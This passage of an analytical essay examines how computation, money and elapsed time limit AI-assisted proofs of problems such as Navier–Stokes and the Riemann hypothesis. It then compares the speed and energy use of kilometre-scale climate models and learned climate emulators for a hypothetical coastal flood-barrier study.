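The rise from 10,000 to 44,000 dollars per problem is not a reliable measure of diminishing returns, because the two figures come from different procedures. Most of the later attempts were on problems Astra had already failed to solve once, which were therefore harder than average. The later attempts also combined larger budgets with repeated tries, so it is difficult to tell which helped. Astra failed on problem 548 in the first run after spending at least 545 dollars but solved it in another attempt for 363, so luck or a change in the software must have made the difference. Solving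 problem 571 cost more than any attempt in the first run could spend, so it may have required a larger budget.

The 172 failures suggest that Astra's ability was the main limit on those 56 problems. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance was very probably below 2 percent, though Astra could instead have had a good chance on a few problems and none on many others. Cost may also explain some failures, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI gives the example of a proof by an OpenAI model, released in May 2026, which settled a famous conjecture of Erdős about points at equal distances. The proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model that found such an argument within its 300 dollars could easily run out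 of money before finishing the formal proof.

### Why the next gain costs several times as much

Repeated attempts bring smaller and smaller gains for a simple reason. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a one in three chance of success, as the record on problem 548 loosely suggests, three independent attempts give a 70 percent chance of at least one success and six give 91 percent. The second three attempts take as much computation as the first three but add only 21 percentage points, because they help only if the first three fail.

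The cost rises much faster across a collection of problems whose difficulty varies widely. Take 40 invented problems in four groups of ten, where a single attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time in the easiest group, then 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent in the others:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 27 |

Beyond ten attempts, each additional nine or ten solutions takes ten times as much computation as everything before. By then the system has solved nearly all the easier problems, so it must use the new attempts on a group where success is ten times rarer. A graph of solutions against the logarithm of compute would be nearly a straight line. But the wait doesn't have to grow with the amount of computation, since a thousand copies of the system could make a thousand attempts at the same time.

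Longer reasoning within one attempt can behave similarly, but it also takes more elapsed time because each token depends on those before it. Suppose a proof requires ten choices in a row, each between three plausible ideas of which only one works, giving 59,049 possible routes. If the system discovers a wrong choice only at the end, ten times as much computation lets it search about two choices deeper. But if it can recognise each wrong idea as soon as it tries it, it needs at most 30 trials for the whole proof. A system with good judgement, or a way to test intermediate results, can therefore avoid searching many of the routes.

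A more capable model raises the chance that each attempt succeeds. If it is ten times as likely to succeed on each of the harder problems, one of its attempts is worth about ten of the old model's. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra was the cheaper way to solve these problems because GPT-5.6 Sol solved none at any price Epoch AI paid. Adamczewski and Bloom would like someone to measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget and with the number of attempts. Their own results can't show this because they include only two totals, and the conditions changed between them.

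### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI spent far more on a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe how fluids move, and weather forecasters and aircraft designers use them. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

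OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 1 September the company set groups of AI agents, all running an unreleased model, to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. Its staff also used its programming tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

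The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for this problem. If 10,000 of them had worked throughout the 88 hours, each would have averaged 41 tokens a second, not far from the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent writing at that rate would have needed a century. The work evidently divided well, even though the agents had to exchange 2.7 million messages. The proof also can't have required a chain of thought longer than 88 hours, which at 54 tokens a second is about 17 million tokens, less than a fiftieth of the earlier billion-token chain.

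OpenAI put the computing cost of its reported Navier-Stokes solution at millions of dollars, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The 130 billion tokens used would cost $5.2 million at Anthropic's price for the fast mode of Claude Opus 5.5. The system used another 170 billion tokens on the other problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, but solved no other Millennium problem. OpenAI measured its computing cost and the token counts itself.

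The 88 hours also don't include earlier work. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, including decades of papers on the equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using Codex, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about their results. When Buckmaster asked whether the model had learned from their drafts, OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out some benefit from anonymised user data, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal investigation found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system.

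The obstacles to solving this problem were money and model quality, not elapsed time. Most research groups couldn't have paid for the attempt. OpenAI had the money before September but lacked a good enough model. It began training the one it used on 28 August, four days before the effort started.

Official acceptance takes far longer. Clay announced on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its prize rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown without outside force, which would be a stronger result. Outsiders can't fully check it until the two release the numerical data that a key step depends on.

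### Hundreds of results from single prompts

A month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that an internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI estimates that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription service.

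That average covers only the successes. If failed attempts took just as long, the 4,000 problems would have used 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each group of results. The true figure could be higher or lower, and nobody outside OpenAI can convert it into dollars because the company hadn't put the model on sale. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results. OpenAI followed some of this advice. Many of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean proofs that anyone can check by machine, but mathematicians have to read the arguments in the rest.

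Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 Erdős problems as solved by 29 October, many through this release. That is 12 more than Astra solved in all its attempts. A model only weeks newer solved problems on which Astra had failed at several hundred dollars an attempt, which again suggests that Astra was limited more by ability than by money. OpenAI hasn't said how much computation those problems took, so they may have needed more than the average three hours.

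Prices can therefore fall while bills rise. Each new model or more efficient chip makes problems of a given difficulty cheaper to solve, and the most ambitious customers use the savings to attempt harder problems, with more agents and longer chains of reasoning. If the price of solving a problem like Navier–Stokes fell tenfold a year, as the IEA found for the energy used per AI task, a proof that cost $5 million in 2026 would cost $5,000 in 2029. But the IEA's figure describes much more ordinary tasks, and nobody can know the rate for problems this hard until later models have solved the same ones.

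How long the high price lasts matters mainly to customers who can wait. A company that wants a better battery material within the next decade may do best to let others pay for the first expensive attempts. The coastal authority can't wait, so it would have to pay whatever the first capable system costs. Even several million dollars might be acceptable if it reliably bought the right answer, because the barrier will protect a city for decades.

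### Proved in weeks, checked in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He had worked on it with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline in his announcement, which starts with a related result in OpenAI's October release and ends 41 days later with the finished proof. Alpöge writes that he found the right direction and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Other accounts describe months of guided work, so the 41 days probably leave out some preparation.

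Nobody outside Anthropic can say what the proof cost or whether money was a constraint, because Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of the company's computing power he used, according to Grey Enlightenment's personal blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). A failed attempt is a poor guide to how long a problem will remain unsolved. OpenAI's agents tried the Riemann hypothesis without success in early September, and about ten weeks later Alpöge and Claude had a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

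The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to read, but machines checked it within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 of its files compiled without errors on the day of the release. An independently written checker then checked the complete proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it. Checkers written separately in this way are unlikely to all share the same fault.

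People still had to confirm that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean proves exactly the statement it is given. This was quick only because Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained the statement and experts had examined it carefully. A newly written statement would need the same examination before anyone could rely on the proof.

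Understanding the proof will take much longer than checking it. Understanding AI expects mathematicians to spend the next few months searching it for insights. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks extracting its main ideas will take years. How much this delays the benefits depends on what people want from the proof. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and people could use them without that assumption as soon as the proof passed its checks. Anyone who wants to apply the proof's methods to other problems has to wait until a person or another AI system can explain them.

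The coastal authority couldn't get a certificate like this for its projection. Lean could in principle confirm that a climate program solves its equations to a stated accuracy, but not that those equations describe clouds, ice and ocean currents well enough to set the height of a barrier. To check that, climate scientists have to run the model and compare its results with observations.

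## Simulating the climate directly

A climate model is a program that calculates how the air, sea, land and ice change over time. How long a run takes depends mostly on how finely the model divides up the world.

### What a climate model calculates

The model covers the globe with a grid of columns and divides each column of air into layers of cells, one above another. For each cell it stores values such as temperature, wind speed and humidity. Equations for the movement of air, heat and water give how fast each value is changing, based on conditions in that cell and its neighbours. The model uses these rates to calculate the atmosphere's state a few seconds or minutes later, then repeats the calculation from the new state. It simulates the ocean in the same way, and the ocean and atmosphere exchange heat, water and momentum at regular intervals.

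*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a very fine version of this grid. German and Swiss institutions jointly developed the model, ICON. It has 336 million columns of air, each with 90 layers, and 238 million columns of sea, each with up to 72. It also tracks soil, vegetation, sea ice and the movement of carbon. Describing the simulated world at one moment takes about 790 billion numbers, and the model updates the atmosphere every 10 simulated seconds.

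The grid spacing is the distance between neighbouring columns, 1.25 km in this version of ICON. Most global climate models have used 50 to 100 km, which is far too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms. Instead, they use a formula to estimate how much rain a cell's storms would produce and how much heat they would carry upwards, based on the cell's average temperature and humidity. Scientists adjust such formulas until the model reproduces the climate of recent decades, but nobody can be sure that the same settings will be right for a much warmer climate.

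### Why a few kilometres matter

At spacings below about 5 km, a model can calculate much of the rising air in a thunderstorm directly, so it depends less on the formula. It can also represent individual valleys, headlands and small islands, which affect where heavy rain falls. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *SD3*, a paper on a fast Chinese model, that coarse models' errors in tropical rainfall are often larger than the changes they predict.

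A French run at 2.6 km shows some of the benefit. *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon, 2026) compared the run's errors with those of 40 older climate models on six measures, including rainfall, cloud cover and surface temperature. The run ranked among the best, although it made most of the regions examined slightly too wet. It also predicted changes in rainfall over small islands that the coarser models could not show. The comparison slightly favors the French run, because the older models had to calculate sea temperature, while the French run took it from whichever older model had given the most realistic results in tests. The six measures are also long-term averages, so they don't test how well the run simulates the rare storms that a flood barrier has to withstand.

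Finer grids don't remove every approximation. Liang and colleagues say that simulating shallow clouds directly would need a grid spacing of 10 to 100 metres, so even ICON has to estimate their effects.

### The cube rule

Halving the grid spacing in both horizontal directions gives four times as many columns. It also roughly halves the longest time step the model can use, because if air travels much further than one cell in a step, small errors can grow until the results are meaningless. A jet-stream wind of 100 metres a second crosses a 10 km cell in 100 seconds and a 1.25 km cell in 12.5 seconds. ICON uses steps of 75 and 10 seconds at these spacings. Four times the columns and twice the steps require eight times the computation, so computation grows with the cube of the refinement. Going from 100 km to 1.25 km, a factor of 80, takes about half a million times as much.

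A machine with four times as many chips can process the extra columns in parallel, but it still has to take the extra steps in order. Liang and colleagues tested both effects. On 384 chips, their model simulated 1,492 days per day of computing with a 12 km grid. When they kept the grid and the chips but used the short steps that a 1.5 km grid needs, the speed fell to 245. They then refined the grid itself to 1.5 km, which gave it 64 times as many columns, and used 64 times as many chips. The speed fell only to 206, so nearly all of the slowdown came from the shorter steps.

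This makes very fine models slow even with unlimited chips. Refining ICON from 1.25 km to 100 metres would require about 156 times as many chips to keep each step as fast as before, and the simulation would still need 12.5 times as many steps.

### The fastest global runs

Climate modellers measure speed by temporal compression, which is simulated time divided by elapsed time. A model with a temporal compression of 100 simulates 100 days in one day. Klocke and colleagues compare runs at different spacings by applying the cube rule in reverse, which estimates how fast each model would run at 1.25 km on the same machine:

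| Model | Spacing | Parts of the climate it calculates | Hardware | Temporal compression | Rescaled to 1.25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM | 3.25 km | air, land | 32,768 AMD chips on Frontier (US) | 458 | 26 |
| ICON | 1.25 km | air, land, vegetation, full ocean, carbon | 20,480 Nvidia superchips on JUPITER (Germany) | 145.7 | 145.7 |
| SD3 | 1.5 km | air, land, simplified upper ocean | 24,576 chips on a Chinese supercomputer | 205.7 | 119 |
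| ARP-GEM2 | 2.6 km | air, land | 220 ordinary processors | 200 | 22 |

SD3, which a Beijing weather company built with Chinese research institutes, is faster than ICON in its own tests, but ICON is faster after rescaling. SD3 also does less, because it calculates only the upper layer of the sea and pulls its temperature towards the usual value for the season. However, its chips read memory less than half as fast as ICON's, and these models spend most of their time moving data. With about 54 percent of ICON's total memory speed, SD3 reached 82 percent of ICON's rescaled temporal compression, partly by storing most of its numbers in 32 bits instead of 64. In November 2026, SD3 was a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, which ICON had won the year before, according to 赵 (2026), in *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围*.

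Simulating the full ocean adds very little to ICON's running time. Each superchip combines a graphics processor with an ordinary one, and ICON calculates the ocean on the ordinary processors while the graphics processors calculate the atmosphere.

ARP-GEM2, the French model, is much more efficient than its rescaled figure suggests, since it used a tiny fraction of the others' hardware. It can take long time steps, partly because it assumes that air doesn't accelerate strongly up or down. Liang and colleagues consider that assumption invalid at grid spacings below 4 km, where simulated storms have powerful updraughts. The model's average rainfall results suggest that it still works reasonably well at 2.6 km, but they are weak evidence about its most violent storms, and the assumption would be even less accurate at the rescaled 1.25 km.

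The two highest rescaled figures come from very short tests. ICON's test covered three simulated hours and took about 74 seconds, while SD3's covered one simulated day and took seven minutes. Neither figure includes the time needed to start the model, and ICON saved no results until the end. SCREAM ran for 40 simulated days. Liang and colleagues argue that SD3 has also proved stable in forecasting, where it has produced two ten-day forecasts every day for five years, a total of about a century of simulated weather, on a grid that is finest over China. But each forecast starts again from fresh observations, so this record provides little evidence about the slow drift that can spoil a simulation lasting decades.

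ICON's developers planned a much longer test. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology said in *MPI-M to be one of the first users of Europe's fastest supercomputer* (2025) that it would simulate a full year at about 1 km from May 2025 and expected to finish by the end of October. Klocke and colleagues gave the length as 13 months. At the record speed, that would take less than three days of computing. The institute announced its prize in November 2025, in *ICON team receives international recognition for groundbreaking achievements in high-performance computing*, but did not report a finished year. In July 2026 the German Climate Computing Center, DKRZ (2026), presented the first longer ICON runs with the ocean's carbon cycle, which had a spacing of 2.5 km. The run at 1.25 km had apparently still not produced a published result. JUPITER was new and incomplete in 2025, which may explain part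 of the delay. Getting access to a machine and making a long run work on it can evidently take far longer than the calculation.

### A century at ICON's speed

At 145.7 simulated days per day, ICON would need 251 days to simulate a century (36,525 days). The 20,480 superchips are rated at 680 watts each, or 13.9 megawatts in total. Over 251 days they would use about 84 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 8.4 million dollars. The chips may draw less than their rating, because the graphics processors spend much of the time waiting for data.

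Simulating the fifty years that the coastal authority asked about would take half as long, around four months. That meets the authority's deadline if it can use most of Europe's fastest supercomputer throughout and nothing goes wrong. Power is a smaller obstacle, because the run would need less than 2 percent of what the equipment at the largest AI data centre can draw.

Using more chips shortens the wait, but by less and less. The first four rows below are measurements, and the last is a projection by Klocke and colleagues for roughly the whole of JUPITER. The times and energy use for a century follow from them:

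| Superchips | Temporal compression | Time for a century | Energy (gigawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 on JUPITER | 32.7 | 3.1 years | 37 |
| 4,096 on JUPITER | 59.5 | 1.7 years | 41 |
| 8,192 on Alps (Switzerland) | 91.8 | 13 months | 52 |
| 20,480 on JUPITER | 145.7 | 251 days | 84 |
| 24,576 (projected) | 150 | 244 days | 98 |

Doubling the chips from 2,048 to 4,096 makes the model 1.8 times as fast. The last 4,096 chips would save only a week. Similarly, SD3 runs about three times as fast on eight times as many chips. Energy use also rises, because chips still draw power while waiting for data or for one another. Simulating a century in eight months instead of three years would take more than twice as much electricity.

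### The time-step limit

Simulating a century in 10-second steps takes about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> steps. To finish in one day, the machine would have to complete each step in 0.27 milliseconds. At the record speed, ICON takes about 69 milliseconds per step, roughly 250 times as long.

More chips of the same kind can't close that gap. Amdahl's law suggests splitting the time for a simulated day into a fixed part and a part that the chips share. If the first and fourth rows of the table set the two parts, the formula is

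$$\text{seconds per simulated day} \approx 365 + 2{,}277 \times \frac{2{,}048}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of superchips. It gives a temporal compression of 57 for 4,096 chips and 92 for 8,192, very close to the measured 59.5 and 91.8. With unlimited chips only the 365 seconds would remain, so the temporal compression would never exceed about 237 and a century would take at least five months. Four measurements are not much to extrapolate from, and a very large machine might do worse, since the cost of communication tends to grow.

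The fixed part exists because a graphics processor needs a lot of work at once to run efficiently. In ICON's 10 km tests, speed levelled off when each chip had about 10,800 columns. At the record speed in the 1.25 km tests, each had about 16,400, so there was little room to split the work further. Chips also have to swap data along the edges of their regions. The part of the ocean calculation that finds the height of the sea surface requires all the processors involved to communicate with one another repeatedly. Klocke and colleagues warn that this communication could limit larger runs, although they have since rewritten that part of the calculation.

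Physical limits allow much faster simulations. Light travels about 80 km in 0.27 milliseconds, so a machine the size of a building isn't too large for such short steps. The delay between chips is a more serious problem. If each exchange takes 6.8 microseconds, the base delay Erdil assumed for AI chips, only about 40 exchanges fit into one step, with no time left for arithmetic. Simulating a century in a day would therefore require hardware with much faster connections, or a method that takes fewer, longer steps.

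A superintelligent system would presumably start with the software, where people are still finding large gains. ICON's team made the land and vegetation code 8 to 10 times as fast by recording its long sequence of small tasks once and then replaying it. They also removed the instructions that programmers had added for particular machines from the core of the atmosphere code, and let a program generate optimised code from what remained. The result was less than half as long as the hand-tuned version and ran faster. But that core already reads memory at about half the maximum rate, so even perfect code could only about double its speed unless it moved less data or took longer time steps.

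### Running parts of a century side by side

Saint-Martin and colleagues avoided one long chain of steps by dividing their ARP-GEM2 run, which covers the 124 years from 1976 to 2099, into four segments of about 30 years. At 200 simulated days per day, the undivided run would have taken seven and a half months, while each segment took about two months. The segments were evidently meant to run at the same time, which would cover the whole period in about two months on 440 computers. The work used around 2 percent of the yearly computing budget of Météo-France, the French weather service.

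A segment that starts in 2038 normally has to wait for the state of the world at the end of 2037. The atmosphere's exact starting state stops mattering within weeks, but the ocean stores heat for decades, so a simulation can't begin with a guess about the sea in 2038. ARP-GEM2 reads sea temperatures from an earlier run of NorESM instead of simulating the ocean itself. NorESM is a coarser Norwegian model, and the run used a scenario with very high emissions. Since those temperatures already existed for every year up to 2099, all four segments could start on the same day.

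In principle, the same method could go much further and split the simulation into 124 one-year segments. Each would take less than two days, plus whatever time the air and soil needed to settle at the start. NorESM still had to simulate all those years in order first, but that was much quicker because its grid is far coarser. The method uses the coarser model for the parts of the climate that depend on conditions many years earlier, and the finer model for the rest.

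This leaves out the interaction between sea and air. A real hurricane stirs up cold water, which can weaken it, but a storm in ARP-GEM2 can't change the sea beneath it. The fine model also inherits NorESM's errors. If NorESM warms the North Atlantic too slowly, ARP-GEM2 will too, and the extra detail in its rainfall may make the result look more reliable than it is. Saint-Martin and colleagues call the missing ocean their main limitation and plan to address it in later work. The limitation matters to the coastal authority because the temperature of the nearby sea affects both heavy rain and some of the storms that cause surges.

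### What an interactive ocean adds

Ghosh, Cheedela and colleagues (2026), in *Century-long kilometre-scale Ocean eddy-rich global climate simulation with the coupled IFS CY48R1-FESOM*, show how much longer the chain of calculations becomes when the model simulates the ocean too. Their grid points are 9 km apart in the atmosphere and about 5 to 11 km apart in the ocean, close enough to capture the large eddies that carry much of the ocean's heat. On about 300 computers, the model simulates roughly one year per day.

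They first ran the model for 50 years under 1950 conditions, because a newly started ocean drifts for decades as it adjusts to the model, and a user could mistake this drift for climate change. They then started two more runs from the end of that one. The historical run followed the real changes in greenhouse gases and other influences from 1950 to 2014, while the other kept 1950 conditions for a century to show how much drift remained. They later extended the historical run to 2050.

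The longest sequence of runs therefore covers 50 simulated years of settling, 65 of history and 36 of future, and would take about five months of continuous running. Only the control run could be done in parallel. At ICON's speed and grid spacing, 50 years of settling alone would take another four months, although its developers used less computation by preparing the ocean in a separate run that didn't simulate the atmosphere.

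Long chains also make mistakes slow to correct. Ghosh and colleagues traced a warm Antarctica in their results to an error in the initial snow cover. Correcting such an error properly can require rerunning everything after it. A system that checked its starting conditions more carefully than people do could save months without faster hardware.

### Why one run is not enough

Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a single run shows only one possible future. Suppose the barrier has to withstand a storm that has a 1 percent chance of striking in any year. A 30-year run has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one such storm. A hundred runs of that length would contain about 30 of them, which is enough for a rough estimate of how high the water gets.

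The authority also doesn't know how much carbon dioxide people will emit, or which model is closest to the truth. An ensemble can include several scenarios and models as well as different starting points. For example, *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) describes how the European nextGEMS project ran two models for 30 years from 2020 under the same scenario, both at a resolution of about 10 km in the atmosphere and 5 km in the ocean. ARP-GEM2's century-long simulation is a single run, so it can't show how much another model's results would differ.

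Running an ensemble's simulations at the same time uses a large machine more efficiently than running them one after another. Klocke and colleagues estimate that JUPITER could simulate two scenarios, with three 30-year runs each, in about half a year. Each run would use 4,096 superchips at a temporal compression of 59.5. (Six such groups need slightly more chips than the machine has, so each group would have to be a little smaller.) Doing the six runs one after another on 20,480 chips would make each run more than twice as fast, but the whole set would take 15 months and use about twice the energy.

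A large global ensemble at this spacing is beyond any existing site. A thousand fifty-year runs, with 4,096 superchips each, would need about 4 million superchips and 2.8 gigawatts for ten months. But the coastal authority only needs to simulate one stretch of coast. A region of 1,000 by 1,000 km has about 640,000 columns at 1.25 km, so 39 superchips would each carry the same load as in ICON's record run. A thousand such runs would need about 39,000 superchips, fewer than two machines the size of JUPITER contain. They would use roughly 80 gigawatt-hours, about as much as simulating the whole globe for a century.

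But simulating a smaller region doesn't shorten the wait, because the time step depends on the grid spacing, not the area. Simulating fifty years still takes 158 million steps, or four months at 69 milliseconds each. The serial bound of 2.8 hours in the earlier worked example was therefore very optimistic for a model this fine. A regional model also needs a global one to supply the weather at its edges, which can introduce errors.

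A coarser grid saves time and hardware. On 160 superchips, a 10 km version of ICON with an interactive ocean but no ocean biology or chemistry runs about 800 times faster than real time. Simulating fifty years takes 23 days, and a thousand global runs would use about 60 gigawatt-hours. Such an ensemble would give the authority a good estimate of natural variation, but the simulated thunderstorms would again depend heavily on a formula.

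Saint-Martin and colleagues suggest using a fine model to simulate only the 20 years around a chosen level of warming, instead of a whole century, and repeating the simulation with sea temperatures from different models. At ARP-GEM2's speed, each 20-year simulation takes about five weeks. Five of them, run in parallel, would need less computation than the 124-year simulation and would show how much the results depend on the sea temperatures.

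Most climate centres will have to choose carefully which simulations to run for some time. Bull, which is supplying DKRZ's next supercomputer, expects the machine to open to users in early 2028 and to use about 75 percent less energy per simulated year than the present one. It will be able to run two global simulations at 5 km resolution at once, so a centre that wants a hundred will have to borrow other machines, wait, or find a way to produce them with less computation.

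## Climate models learned from simulations and observations

A learned climate model, also called an emulator, is a neural network trained to reproduce a climate model's output with far less computation. It could generate a thousand possible fifty-year weather sequences for the coastal authority in days. But the authority can use them only if the network remains accurate in a climate warmer than any in its training data.

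### How a learned model produces weather

*HiRO-ACE* (Perkins, Kwa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. It learned from X-SHiELD, a US government laboratory's model of the atmosphere with a grid spacing of 3.25 km. One network, ACE2S, reproduces the world's weather on a coarse grid, and a second, HiRO, adds local detail to the rainfall.

ACE2S was trained on stored states of the atmosphere, one for every six hours. Perkins and colleagues averaged each state to a grid of about 100 km with eight layers of air. Each averaged state contains roughly two million numbers for temperature, moisture and wind, while ICON uses 790 billion for its simulated world. In training, the network receives one state and the sea temperatures, then predicts the state six hours later. The software compares this prediction with the stored state and adjusts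 the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection.

ACE2S simulates longer periods by using each prediction as the starting state for the next. A year takes 1,461 steps, so small errors can add up. Training therefore includes some sequences of up to 20 steps, or five days. But a network that predicts the next few days well can still drift into the wrong climate over several years. Perkins and colleagues trained four versions that differed only in their random starting points, then ran each for five simulated years, which takes about five minutes per version. One version had much larger long-term errors than the others.

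A network trained only to keep its average error small tends to blur the weather. If a storm could end up in either of two places, the network may predict moderate rain in both, because choosing the wrong one would produce a larger error. ACE2, an earlier version of ACE2S, produced only a third of the correct variability in rainfall at the smallest scales of its grid. ACE2S receives random noise at every step, and its training rewards a realistic range of sharp forecasts. Running it again with different noise gives another possible sequence of weather, so it is well suited to ensembles.

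HiRO takes the coarse rainfall and wind and a detailed map of the land's height, and generates rainfall on a 3 km grid. It was trained on pairs of coarse and fine X-SHiELD data, and it gradually turns random noise into a plausible rainfall pattern. In one test near southern China, ACE2S showed a tropical cyclone as a blob with about 300 mm of rain a day at its centre. HiRO turned it into a storm with separate rain bands and a core above 500 mm a day, much like the original. It can't recover the exact storm, because many different storms look the same on a 100 km grid.

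### Where the saving comes from

On one H100 chip, ACE2S simulates about 1,500 years per day, a temporal compression of about 550,000. A century takes 96 minutes. Each step takes 39 milliseconds, not much less than the 69 milliseconds of ICON's record run, but covers six hours instead of ten seconds, so ACE2S needs 2,160 times fewer steps. It also needs only one chip instead of 20,480, because it has so much less to calculate.

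A direct simulation couldn't use six-hour steps, because a jet-stream wind can cross about 20 cells of a 100 km grid in that time. ACE2S has learned what the atmosphere usually looks like six hours after a given state, so it doesn't calculate the movement in between.

In a review called *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the speed comes from such choices. They compared learned models with direct ones that run on graphics processors, and with hybrids that combine physical equations and neural networks. For each model they calculated

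$$\text{adjusted speed} = \frac{\text{simulated years per day} \times \text{variables} \times \text{layers}}{\text{number of chips}}$$

After an adjustment for grid spacing alone, the learned models looked much faster than the direct ones. Adjusting for time step length as well removed most of the difference, and the adjusted speed was roughly proportional to grid cell area times step length. The comparison is rough because the models ran on different hardware and it excludes training computation. It suggests that learned models are faster mostly because they compute less, with fewer variables and layers, coarser grids and longer steps.

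The saving is still large when the models use similar grids. Beucler and colleagues report that, on a similar 100 km grid, ACE2 has about 130 times the throughput of its physics-based reference model and uses about 700 times less energy per simulated year.

Learned models can include the ocean too. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (Wu, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) combined ACE2S with a learned ocean model that reaches the sea floor and advances five days at a time. The reference model, E3SMv3, simulates 28 years a day on 105 computers, while the learned version simulates 1,105 years a day on one H100, about 40 times as fast. The learned version includes the interaction between sea and air that the French ARP-GEM2 run left out, but so far it covers only the stable climate before industrialisation.

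### The long simulation comes first

HiRO-ACE's low running costs depend on a direct simulation that somebody had to complete beforehand. (A gigajoule is 278 kilowatt-hours.)

| Stage | Time | Energy (gigajoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating 11 years with X-SHiELD | about 92 days on 27,648 processor cores | more than 800 |
| Training ACE2S and HiRO | 7 days and 4 days on eight H100s | 6 to 8 |
| Producing ten years of 3 km rainfall for nearly the whole globe | about two months of work for one H100 | 4 |

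X-SHiELD ran at 0.12 simulated years per day and used almost 99 percent of the energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about 22,000 dollars, so for most users the three-month wait matters more than the energy.

Once X-SHiELD has produced the ten-year dataset used to train HiRO-ACE, simulating a thousand more decades would take about 4,000 gigajoules with HiRO-ACE, compared with 746,000 with X-SHiELD. Training HiRO-ACE saves no energy for anyone who needs only that first dataset.

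A user interested in one region saves more. HiRO needs 45 minutes on one H100 to add detail to a year of rainfall over a 16-by-16-degree area, about 1,800 km from north to south. For a thousand fifty-year sequences, the two networks together would need about 38,000 chip-hours, so a thousand chips could finish in less than two days, using about 27 megawatt-hours. A thousand regional runs with ICON would take four months and use roughly 3,000 times as much energy, although ICON would calculate far more than rainfall and on a finer grid.

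But HiRO-ACE learned from simulated weather for 2014 to 2022. Before relying on it for 2070, the authority would want to add a detailed simulation of a warmer world to its training data. Simulating another 11 years with X-SHiELD would take three months, training about a week and the final runs two days. The total is only slightly less than the four months a single fifty-year run would take at ICON's speed, but the authority would get a thousand sequences instead of one.

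Adding machines could shorten this wait if the detailed simulation took its sea temperatures from a coarser model, as the ARP-GEM2 run did. Ten two-year runs could then start on the same day. The first year of each would be set aside to let the model settle, as in X-SHiELD's run, leaving ten usable years after 17 days. This would take ten times as many processors and nearly twice the energy.

### Failures outside the training data

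Neural networks often make large errors on out-of-distribution data, which are unlike anything they were trained on, and a changing climate keeps producing such data. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) compared later periods with 1979–1988 and found that the combined pattern of temperature, moisture, pressure and rainfall had moved further from that of the earlier decade over time.

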